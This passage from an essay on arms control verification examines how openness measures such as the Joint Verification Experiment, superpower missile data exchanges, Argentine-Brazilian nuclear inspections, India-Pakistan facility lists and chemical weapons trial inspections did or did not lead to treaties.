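The Reagan administration dismissed distant seismology as too inaccurate and wanted to measure Soviet tests on site. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, describes the American technique, CORRTEX. The bomb sits in a shaft about 650 metres deep. Technicians drill a slightly deeper hole about ten metres away and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes more and more of the cable, moving towards the surface. Pulses sent down the cable bounce back from the crushed point, so a recorder above ground can track the wave's speed, which is higher for larger explosions.

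For rock like that in Nevada, American analysts fitted the readings to a simple formula:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

R is the radius of the shock wave in metres, W the yield in kilotons, and t the time since detonation in milliseconds. At a given time, the calculated yield rises with roughly the 5.7th power of the radius, so a small error in the radius causes a proportionally much larger error in the yield. The shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion is about 19 metres out after 1.6 milliseconds. If the cable is one metre from where the analysts think it is, their yield estimate can be wrong by a third, or 50 kilotons.

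In April 1987 the Soviet Union suggested experiments at both test sites to compare methods. Twenty experts from each side visited the other's site in January 1988, and in May the two governments signed a 105-page agreement on the Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would explode one of its own bombs at home, near the 150-kiloton limit, while the other measured the explosion with sensors in the ground and with distant seismometers. Each side also gave the other data on five of its past tests. Soviet engineers said they could not drill two deep holes so close together with the precision the Americans required, so the United States flew in a rig and crew on seven of its largest transport aircraft. By June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*, 34 American technicians were at the Soviet site, and Soviet scientists in Nevada had already attended three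 other American tests.

The visitors could have learned far more than the yield. Chemical analysis of the debris gives an accurate yield but may also reveal how a bomb works, so governments do not usually consider it for monitoring treaties. The cables also pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, and a detailed analysis of the pulse would reveal sensitive facts about the bomb's design and performance. American engineers therefore built their recorder not to capture this information, and the United States could insist on the same for Soviet equipment in Nevada. Placing the cable in a separate hole also kept it away from the bomb. The size and shape of the canister holding the bomb can distort the shock wave, so inspectors needed to check them, but they had to see only the outside.

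Secrecy reduced the accuracy of the joint experiments. The Soviet Union had first suggested that each side bring its own bomb to the other's site. The visitors would then have known the yield from the design and could have checked every method against it. But both governments would have needed assurance that this would not reveal weapon secrets, and in the end each used its own bomb on its own territory. Nobody outside the host's laboratories had an independent figure for the yield, so the two sides agreed to treat the reading from a cable in the bomb's shaft as the true one.

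The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one on 14 September. The Nevada results embarrassed the United States. Press reports put the expected yield at about 140 kilotons, and readings from distant seismometers were consistent with that figure. CORRTEX measurements gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the Americans' own preferred method had shown them to be in violation. Lamb calculated that if the yield was really 140 kilotons and CORRTEX was as precise as the State Department said, the probability of two readings that high was about one in 300. After the second test, the White House nevertheless said in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) that the experiments had demonstrated the method's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness".

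The experiment supports the second half of that claim better than the first. It showed that two nuclear laboratories could work side by side at a test site for months and still protect their designs, but not that CORRTEX was better than seismology. In 1988 the US Congress's technology office had found that well-calibrated seismology would do about as well, and the experiment gave no reason to doubt that finding.

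### The 1990 protocol and the comprehensive ban

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol on 1 June 1990. Its terms appear in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990).

| Planned yield of the test | What the other side may do |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kilotons | Inspect the site and its geology |
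| Above 50 kilotons | Also measure the shock wave in the ground and record at seismic stations inside the country |
| Above 150 kilotons | The treaty forbids the test |

The protocol also made permanent the kind of protection the experiment had required. Monitoring equipment had to include devices that limited what it could collect, and the host could escort visitors everywhere and examine their equipment and baggage. The committee still expected Soviet intelligence to exploit the visits and complained that no one had finished a full assessment of the risk.

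The openness also led American government experts to lower their estimates of how large past Soviet tests had been, because they now knew more about Soviet geology and had on-site measurements for calibration. The committee concluded that it could rule out any major violation since 1976. The evidence was consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches for which nobody could think of a good military reason. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, sixteen years after its signing.

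Few cases better support the claim that openness can unblock a treaty. The stated obstacle was a dispute about measurement, which ended after the two sides ran an experiment on measurement and wrote the method into the protocol. The political explanation still has some force, because the experiment itself came out of Gorbachev's new policy and a summit. Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that the dispute was largely a pretext, which would mean that the experiment removed an obstacle the administration had created itself. They quote a former Pentagon official who said that colleagues hostile to a complete ban valued CORRTEX because it was useless for monitoring one, so time spent on it delayed the ban.

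Participants, however, stress the personal contact between scientists. On the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* page, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, calls his team's contact with American weapon scientists the main result. Friendships seem to have lasted, and ten years later experts from the two countries met in the Russian weapons town of Snezhinsk to rehearse inspections under the comprehensive test ban. But these recollections come from people whose later work grew out of the contact.

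The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, so American teams never used their new rights under the protocol to measure a Soviet test.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, took almost nothing technical from the Joint Verification Experiment. CORRTEX works only when the host announces a test and lets someone drill beside it, and under a complete ban there are no announced tests. The treaty's seismic network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations instead grew directly out of the designs and trials of the Group of Scientific Experts. Supporters of CBMs would hope to see earlier procedures reused in this way. But the same history shows how little the procedures could do alone, since the group had sketched a network of that size by 1978, eighteen years before the treaty.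 In the intervening years, the Cold War ended, a popular movement in Kazakhstan helped close the Soviet test site there, and the US Congress imposed a testing moratorium in 1992.

The 1996 treaty also avoids the old quarrel over three or seven visits a year by setting no quota. A state that suspects a test can request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres, which 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve. Nobody has used this procedure because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine are missing, including China, the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Senators debated, among other issues, verification and whether American warheads would stay reliable without tests, and greater openness by other countries could not have resolved the second concern.

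### Counting silos from space

In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves, since visitors might learn about warheads and the devices that help them get past defences. Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, the first agreement to limit their long-range missiles, which did not include inspections.

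Satellites were the main technical reason the missile limits needed no joint experiments. By 1972 American satellites could reliably photograph missile silos but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. The Soviet delegation supplied hardly any data. The agreement froze land-based launchers without stating how many either side had, and the United States relied on its own count of 1,618 Soviet launchers. According to a well-known story from the talks, General Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians in the Soviet delegation.

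The promise that came closest to openness was part of the missile agreement itself, in which each side undertook not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. Although satellites made it possible to check a limit, the agreement also depended on the Soviet build-up, which made a limit acceptable to Moscow. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, but by 1972 it had more land-based launchers than the United States.

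Soviet disclosure grew with later agreements.

| Agreement | Soviet or Russian data | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Almost none | None |
| SALT II, 1979 | Number of launchers of each kind | None |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Numbers, locations and technical details of the banned missiles | Yes, including a permanent post at one factory gate |
| START, 1991 | The same for long-range forces, plus data from missile test flights | Yes, of a dozen kinds |
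| New START, 2010 | Updated figures twice a year | Up to 18 a year |

The SALT II figures listed 2,504 Soviet launchers and bombers. The Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov reportedly told his American counterpart that handing over the figures had repealed 400 years of Russian history. The Americans learned little from them that they had not already counted. Even with this disclosure, the Senate never approved the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

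Satellites alone could not verify the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, because the missiles were small and carried on trucks. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time. As agreement came closer, US agencies realised that under such terms Soviet officers could ask to see American stealth and radar work, and the CIA suggested dropping inspections altogether. The final treaty allowed visits to listed sites and a sensor at the factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Coe and Vaynman see this as support for their view that rivals accept inspections only when the inspections reveal little else.

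In all these agreements, the two countries agreed to share data as part of the same deal that set the limits, not as an earlier step toward it. Each treaty made the next easier to write, and START's inspectors used many procedures from the INF Treaty. On missiles, then, the two countries became used to openness mostly through arms control. The main exception is the rule about who arranges inspections on an ally's territory, which the INF negotiators borrowed from the Stockholm talks.

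### Hotline, ships and launch notices

The two governments also adopted measures that they could justify on their own merits, not as steps towards something else. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two sides agreed to link their capitals by teleprinter. The hotline began working on 30 August, more than three weeks after the signing of the test ban, so it cannot have helped negotiate the treaty. The alarm caused by the crisis led to both the hotline and the test ban.

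US and Soviet warships and aircraft used to harass each other, sometimes to the point of collision, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement was meant to stop collisions from turning into battles. It requires captains to keep clear of each other's formations, forbids them to practise attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and requires the two navies to meet every year to review complaints. These rules restrict behaviour as well as providing information, but they do not limit weapons. The governments signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, one day before SALT I. The annual meetings mostly continued through the worst years of the 1980s, but no treaty limiting the two navies' conventional warships followed, so the agreement failed as a stepping stone to arms control.

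Under an agreement of May 1988, each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine, including the planned launch and impact areas. The notice is meant to keep a test from looking like an attack by assuring the other side that the launch is routine. It reveals almost nothing extra, since the other side's satellites and radars would detect the launch anyway.

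These measures have now outlasted the limits on long-range weapons. New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. Its transparency measures had broken down earlier. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sharing data, while saying it would respect the ceilings. In Europe, by contrast, the conventional limits failed years before the inspections did. When relations are bad, a warhead ceiling that takes no extra effort to respect may be easier to maintain than visits by an adversary's officers in wartime, which suggests that openness is not always the less demanding step.

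Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that they were not talking and that Washington had turned down Moscow's offer to keep the limits because it preferred a better deal that would include China. Negotiations on a replacement had still not begun in late September, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). In November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but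 that statement set no limits.

The hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the 1988 launch-notification agreement did not depend on New START, and all three remained in force when it expired. It is less clear how much the governments use them. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure line between the two presidents existed but was not in use. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it promised to keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The United States learns from those notices when a Russian test missile will fly, but since 2023 it has had no Russian data or inspections to help it estimate how many warheads Russia has deployed.

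## Argentina and Brazil, India and Pakistan: similar first steps with different results

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, but have never agreed to limit their nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil began to open their nuclear programmes to each other in the second half of the 1980s. By 1991 they had signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons in both countries and under which experts from each country inspected the other's plants.

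### Presidents in each other's enrichment plants

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb about 90, and the same kind of equipment can produce both. A neighbour therefore cannot tell what an enrichment plant is for from its existence alone. In 1983 Argentina announced that it had enriched uranium at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Brazil's military government had started a secret nuclear programme in 1979. The navy built centrifuges, the army planned a reactor well suited to making plutonium, and the air force studied enrichment by laser. International inspectors had no access to any of this work, and both countries rejected the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows only five states to have nuclear weapons.

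Argentina's new civilian government acted first. In May 1985 its foreign ministry proposed that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear work under an arrangement that would protect each side's industrial secrets, according to *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, a Wilson Center collection of archival documents. Brazil was more cautious, and when Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu that November, they agreed only to set up a working group. A month earlier, a Brazilian air force plane had left its route to fly over Pilcaniyeu twice. In August 1986, a Brazilian newspaper reported that the military had dug shafts for a nuclear test at Cachimbo, in the Amazon.

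Sarney then visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987 at Alfonsín's invitation. He sent an envoy to Buenos Aires with news of Brazil's own success in enrichment before Brazil announced it publicly that September. In April 1988 Alfonsín toured the Brazilian navy's pilot plant at Aramar, and the presidents turned the working group into a permanent committee that would meet every 120 days. That November the two sides jointly visited Ezeiza, where Argentina was developing ways to extract plutonium from used fuel.

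A president touring a plant learns little about how much uranium it can enrich. Spektor (2015) argues in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* that the visits were meant to show that elected presidents controlled the programmes, over the objections of some officers.

The committee's work matters more as evidence that CBMs can lead to treaties. By November 1990 it had drawn up a common system for classifying and counting nuclear material, with inspections of every facility in both countries. The new presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, approved the system on 28 November. The *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina* (English text in Burns, 1990) gave the two countries 45 days to exchange lists of all their facilities, declare their stocks and make the first inspections of each other's central records.

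The treaty the foreign ministers signed in Guadalajara on 18 July 1991 made this system binding. It took over nearly a whole verification system from earlier CBMs, whereas Europe's 1990 treaty on conventional forces had taken a zone and some inspection rules.

### How the neighbours inspect each other

The 1991 treaty bans the testing, manufacture, acquisition and possession of nuclear weapons. It also created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check compliance. Each country names half of ABACC's four-member governing commission and half of its twelve-person secretariat. A Brazilian and an Argentine head the secretariat in alternate years.

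ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) explains that the inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries and that the agency calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them permanently. Each country's inspectors visit the other's facilities. They know the technology and have a reason to inspect carefully, but they are also among the people best able to learn from a neighbour's design.

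The inspectors work much like auditors. Each facility declares how much nuclear material it holds, and they check its records by measuring containers and taking samples. They seal stored material and use cameras to monitor it between visits. In 2024 ABACC made 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 further visits to check that plants matched their declared designs. It applied 1,265 seals and had 47 cameras running. Brazil received 15 of the unannounced inspections and about 70 per cent of the inspection effort, partly because inspectors had to monitor the transfer of used fuel at one of its power stations for months. ABACC reports that it made 119 inspections in 2025.

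The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, signed an agreement with the two countries and ABACC in December 1991. The agreement took effect in March 1994, and the IAEA and ABACC now inspect together. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

### The screens at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges designed by its navy. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only a little, so engineers connect many into a cascade. Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the machines, saying that competitors could steal the design.

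To check such a plant, inspectors need to know how much uranium goes in, how much comes out and how enriched it is. They can then calculate whether any is missing without looking inside a centrifuge. Suppose that 1,000 kg of natural uranium enters, containing 7.11 kg of uranium-235. The plant produces 111 kg of fuel-grade uranium at 4 per cent and 889 kg of waste at 0.3 per cent. The product contains 4.44 kg of uranium-235 and the waste 2.67 kg, which add up to the 7.11 kg that entered. If the operator secretly removed 20 kg of the product, the total would be 20 kg short and the uranium-235 0.8 kg short.

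The calculation covers only uranium that the operator has declared. It also does not rule out that the operator reconnects the cascades between visits to enrich uranium well beyond the declared level. Inspectors can look for signs of both undeclared uranium and reconnected cascades by examining the pipes and valves, which show where gas can enter and leave and how the machines are connected.

Critics cited in Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* pointed out that the IAEA did not measure how much enrichment work each centrifuge could do. If a plant could do 30 per cent more work than its operator admitted, it could finish a year's declared production in 40 weeks and spend the other 12 enriching undeclared uranium. Brazil claimed that its equipment was up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier technology, but its secrecy kept outsiders from checking.

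When inspectors arrived in April 2004, Brazil offered to allow tests of the surrounding area and of uranium entering and leaving the plant, but the IAEA wanted more. In October, Brazil showed them the pipes and valves but kept other parts of the centrifuges behind panels. Inspectors returned in November, and the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, then announced an agreement in principle. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) quotes him as confident that the agency could do "credible inspections" while protecting commercially sensitive parts of the plant.

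According to Squassoni and Fite, the compromise apparently let Brazil cover the bearings on which the centrifuges spin in the first of the plant's four modules, but required it to redesign the machines' casings for the others. The IAEA would have extra seals, cameras or similar checks where uranium gas entered and left the cascades. Brazil said the secret was its use of two magnetic bearings where other designs used one. It had also worried that unannounced visits, with two hours' warning, might not leave enough time to cover the sensitive parts.

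The settlement worked because inspectors mostly did not need to see the secret technology to check for cheating. They could track the uranium without seeing how a bearing held up a rotor. This is a form of managed access, also used in chemical plant inspections, which lets a host shield unrelated secrets as long as it still shows compliance. The settlement would not have worked if inspectors could have detected cheating only by studying the bearing.

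Critics had some reason to object. Palmer and Milhollin (2004), in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, warned that the plant could fuel several weapons a year if Brazil configured it to do so, and that the result would set a precedent for Iran. Persistent rumours also held that the panels hid technology Brazil had obtained covertly from Europe or Pakistan. Squassoni and Fite cite critics who said that Urenco, the European enrichment company, had tried the two-bearing design and dropped it as inefficient. Inspectors who agreed not to look behind the panels could not tell whether the design was stolen or original. However, they were there to check for diverted uranium, and the origin of the bearings had little to do with that.

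Brazil began testing the plant with uranium gas in February 2005, and inspections have continued for two decades. In December 2025, ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA in procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, partly at Resende (ABACC, 2025). The remaining weakness is in detecting undeclared work outside the listed plants. Spektor reports that both countries have rejected the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights to look for such work.

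### Lists and missile notices in South Asia

India and Pakistan signed an agreement on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and it took effect in January 1991. Every 1 January, each government gives the other a list of its installations covered by the agreement. The promise is a narrow form of arms control because it restricts the use of weapons, while the list is a CBM that each air force can use to identify places to avoid. The agreement does not limit how many weapons either side may build.

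No one inspects the listed sites. According to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete. Both have a reason to omit sites, since the lists could help the other side choose targets if it decided to attack. NTI adds that Pakistan repeatedly rejected Indian proposals to extend the ban to civilian and economic targets.

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February, in Lahore, they signed a memorandum in which they promised to warn each other of ballistic missile tests and nuclear accidents, discuss their nuclear doctrines, and maintain their separate moratoriums on nuclear testing. Within three months they were fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir, where Pakistani troops had crossed the line dividing the two armies.

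The promise on missile tests nevertheless became a formal agreement in 2005. It requires at least three days' notice and keeps launch sites and impact areas away from the border. It does not cover cruise missiles, such as the unarmed one India accidentally fired into Pakistan in March 2022, although no system of advance notice could have warned of an accident.

A much harder test came in 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, India suspended the treaty that divides the Indus rivers, and Pakistan said it might suspend every agreement with India. In May the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days. India denied reports that it had struck the Kirana Hills, a site long associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme, and the IAEA said no Pakistani nuclear facility had released radiation.

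The exchange of lists survived, and on 1 January 2026 diplomats handed over the lists at the same time in Islamabad and New Delhi, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to the Indian broadcaster News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). There is less evidence on missile notices because the governments do not routinely publish them, but neither appears to have renounced the 2005 agreement.

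The agreement may have discouraged attacks on nuclear sites in May 2025, but both governments had stronger reasons to avoid them, including the risk of radioactive fallout and nuclear retaliation. The continued exchange of lists mostly shows that such a measure can last for decades when it requires almost nothing of either government. Both arsenals grew over those decades, and by early 2025 outside analysts estimated that each country had roughly 170 to 180 warheads.

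### Why only one pair agreed on limits

As a first step, Argentina and Brazil showed each other plants they had hidden from the rest of the world, whereas India and Pakistan exchanged lists that neither side could check. Argentina and Brazil could probably go further because they had less to fear from each other. Spektor, who used declassified documents and a three-day group interview with former officials, finds that neither country feared the other's nuclear work enough to create strong incentives for rivalry. Argentina knew about the shaft at Cachimbo and continued the talks.

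Former officials may remember less fear than they felt at the time. In September 1985, Argentina's ambassador in Brazil asked to meet the foreign minister after reports that the Brazilian army minister favoured building a bomb. Still, by 1984 Argentine military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy.

Territory partly explains the different results. Argentina and Brazil's worst quarrel of the 1970s was over dams and water on the Paraná river. Their military governments settled it in 1979, a Brazilian president visited Argentina in 1980 for the first time in over four decades, and active nuclear cooperation followed. India and Pakistan have fought several wars, most of them over Kashmir, which both still claim. The order of events in South America supports the political explanation, since the settlement came before the nuclear openness.

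Generals began the cooperation between Argentina and Brazil, so democracy alone cannot explain it. Civilian rule mattered more for the later and more intrusive steps. Collor closed the Cachimbo shaft in September 1990, and the Brazilian army's and air force's nuclear projects ended under his government. Pakistan also had a new elected government when it signed the 1988 agreement, but its army kept control of the nuclear programme, so India could gain little from the government's promises. In 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif hosted the Lahore summit while the army was preparing or already carrying out the Kargil operation, and that October the army overthrew him.

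Outside powers pushed the two pairs in opposite directions. The United States pressed Argentina and Brazil to accept international inspection and restricted their access to nuclear technology. Spektor argues that they opened up to each other partly to deflect this pressure, hoping to avoid joining the NPT. India's problem was China, which defeated it in a border war in 1962, tested a nuclear bomb in 1964 and later helped Pakistan's programme. Pakistan proposed mutual nuclear inspections in 1979, six years before Argentina made a similar offer to Brazil. India refused because an agreement with Pakistan alone would have left it facing a nuclear-armed China.

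Neither Argentina nor Brazil had a bomb to give up. Sarney confirmed in 2005 that Brazil's military had once sought one, but Spektor finds that the officers who wanted it never prevailed. Their treaty could set the limit at zero, and inspectors could check it by counting uranium in civilian plants. They could do this even if a panel hid equipment such as a bearing from view. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and by the late 1980s Pakistan could probably build one. To verify a cap on warheads, India and Pakistan would have to reveal something about where they keep them, which an enemy could use in a first strike. It is much harder to keep warheads hidden when inspectors have to count them.

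All four factors favoured Argentina and Brazil, so comparing the two pairs cannot show which mattered most. Adding the superpowers to the comparison helps a little, because they agreed to limits despite having far larger arsenals than India and Pakistan. Possessing weapons therefore does not rule limits out. But the superpowers were not fighting over a shared border, and in 1972 neither needed to match a third nuclear power of similar strength. This suggests that Kashmir and China are the larger obstacles in South Asia, and exchanging more lists would not remove either.

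Menem and Collor needed foreign investment and were willing to restrain the military, so they might have signed a treaty even without the visits and committee meetings of the 1980s. But they would have had to design an inspection system first. Because the committee had already designed one, they could order the first inspections within 45 days.

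## Chemical weapons: how a treaty was reached despite industrial secrets

Inspectors looking for chemical weapons have nothing as distinctive to track as uranium is for nuclear inspectors, because nearly all the ingredients have ordinary uses. A single reaction step turns thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, into mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, used as poison gases in the First World War, are now bulk industrial chemicals. Satellites help little because a nerve-agent factory looks like any other chemical plant from outside.

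The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but let states make and store them. To check a ban on production, governments would have to let foreign inspectors into private plants. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, estimates that the United States alone had 20,000 chemical plants.

A chemical company's product is often no secret, since anyone can buy and analyse it. The company guards how it makes the product cheaply, including the temperature, pressure and length of the reaction, and the catalysts or other additives. Reports that governments sent to the Conference on Disarmament (1989), the Geneva forum that negotiated the ban, show that firms also wanted to hide prices and the names of their suppliers and customers. At one plant, managers worried that inspectors might later work for a competitor.

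### Why the industry came round

American chemical companies had lobbied successfully against the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange during the Vietnam War persuaded them that military work could ruin their image. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American capacity, began to support a ban. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the industry no longer made chemical weapons and so had no sales to lose, while opposing a ban would have badly damaged its reputation. It also wanted to help write the inspection rules rather than leave them to diplomats.

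In September 1989 companies representing about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production met diplomats in Canberra. Their trade associations promised to work for a treaty and kept meeting the negotiators in Geneva. The draft treaty mainly covered plants that made particular dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the associations asked for wider inspection, with random visits to any plant capable of making chemical weapons. This would spread the burden and make cheating harder elsewhere. The US government liked the idea until it realised that the rule would also cover some sensitive military sites, and then had the proposal narrowed.

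The companies' support depended on inspection rules that protected their secrets. Drug companies, by contrast, later opposed inspections for biological weapons.

### From Shikhany to the trial inspections

In April 1984 US Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty with systematic on-site inspection. The Soviet Union dismissed it at once, but it became the basis of the Geneva talks. On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted the principle of challenge inspections, under which a state cannot refuse another state's demand to visit a suspicious site on its territory. He also invited the negotiators to Shikhany, a Soviet chemical weapons installation. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, they visited on 3 and 4 October and saw munitions and a mobile unit for destroying them.

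The Soviet Union had therefore agreed to inspection in principle two months before it opened Shikhany. The visit made this concession more believable, but the hosts chose what to display, and visitors could not tell from the shells they saw how many more were in storage.

Governments then began to rehearse inspections at their own plants. Lewis (1989), in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*, reported that six countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Brazil, had done so by early March 1989, and that up to 15 more planned to. Each government generally used its own inspectors and then shared its findings with the others. This put almost no secrets at risk, because rivals could compare methods without entering each other's factories.

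### A day at a West German plant

On 9 February 1989 five inspectors visited a plant inside a large West German chemical complex. The plant made about 30 products with the same equipment. For a few weeks a year it made an ingredient for medicines and resins that was also on the draft treaty's list of chemicals to monitor. The inspectors wanted to confirm how much of this ingredient the plant had made and that it had not made any chemical warfare agent. They agreed beforehand not to read the parts of the plant's log that recorded temperatures, pressures, additives and reaction times.

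The inspectors began with quantities. The product was made from two liquids, one of which the firm bought from another manufacturer. The firm showed the inspectors its receipts with the supplier's name covered, and its sales lists with the customers' names covered but their countries visible. The ratio of feedstock to product was available in the scientific literature. Suppose 10 tonnes of feedstock can yield at most 14 tonnes of product. A firm that used 50 tonnes could have made up to 70. If its sales and stocks add up to 66 tonnes, ordinary losses explain the difference, but if they add up to 40, the inspectors need to ask where the rest went. This calculation reveals the firm's yield, which might interest a competitor, but not how the firm achieves it.

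The inspectors then looked for warfare agents. Nerve agents such as sarin contain phosphorus, mustard agent contains sulphur and chlorine, and lewisite, another blistering agent, contains arsenic and chlorine. According to the managers, none of these elements belonged in the product or its raw materials. The inspectors took samples around the plant, mixed them, and watched the firm's laboratories test the mixture for these elements. The mixture showed no trace of warfare agents, and the inspectors saw none of the special safety equipment that workers would need to make them. All the results and the papers on quantities stayed locked up at the plant.

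This test worked because the legitimate product did not contain the suspicious elements. It would have been useless at Akzo's plant in West Virginia, where American officials held their own trial later that month, because that plant made flame retardants containing phosphorus. One of them can also be used to make sarin. Six inspectors spent two and a half days there. They compared a year's deliveries with shipments, checked the reactors' daily records, and sent soil, waste water and wipes from the equipment to a Defense Department laboratory. The visit cost the plant about $10,000. The American team concluded that visits alone could not guarantee that a firm's figures were true, because the firm could make an extra batch "off the books" and record the reactor as idle. The team suggested leaving tamper-resistant sensors on the equipment between visits.

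In a French trial in March, the plant secretly diverted a small amount of an ingredient to test the inspectors, who noticed. This is better evidence than the clean results elsewhere, because a trial without cheating cannot show whether inspectors would catch it. But the French inspectors had prepared for several days with the plant's help, and they received their laboratory results only after the inspection had ended.

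### The Wyoming Memorandum and the 1990 accord

The trials dealt mainly with private industry. The United States and the Soviet Union covered their chemical weapons in a separate two-phase arrangement, the Wyoming Memorandum, which their foreign ministers signed at Jackson Hole on 23 September 1989.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Total stock, types of agent, and locations of storage, production and destruction sites | Full inventory of every store, capacity of every weapons factory, and sites used for development since 1946 |
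| Access | Visits to sites chosen by the host | Inspections of sites chosen by the visitor, including challenge inspections |
| Planned timing | Data by the end of 1989, visits from mid-1990 | At least four months before negotiators initialled the treaty |
| What happened | Data in December 1989, and three reciprocal visits to weapons facilities by early 1991 | Data by June 1994, and five inspections by each side |

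In December 1989 the Soviet Union declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The American stockpile was about 31,000 tonnes. Under phase one, each side could temporarily withhold the storage locations of up to 2 per cent of its stockpile.

The detailed second phase was supposed to let each government check the other's figures before it committed to the treaty. But the two sides argued for years about how many inspections to hold and how to conduct them. They reached an agreement in March 1993, which collapsed when Russia asked for changes, and signed another in January 1994, a year after signing the treaty. Each side then received five inspections: two routine, one trial challenge and two full challenges, according to the US government fact sheet *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996). The original memorandum had allowed about three times as many. The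 GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, concluded that because of such delays the convention "did not receive the full benefits" that the two governments had expected (GAO 1994).

The *Agreement on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1990), signed by Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev on 1 June 1990, committed the United States and the Soviet Union to stop producing chemical weapons, start destroying their stocks by the end of 1992, and cut them to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. But the agreement never took effect. Russia wanted more freedom to convert its old weapons factories to civilian use, and it could not afford to destroy its stockpile, a task it expected to cost $5 billion to $6 billion. The two sides also never finished the inspection rules, which were due by the end of 1990.

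### What went into the treaty

Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and it opened for signature in January 1993. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy the ones they have. Plants must declare what they make each year, and a new international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspects them. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and has looser rules for other organic chemicals.

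| Category | Examples | Yearly production that a plant must declare | Notice of a routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
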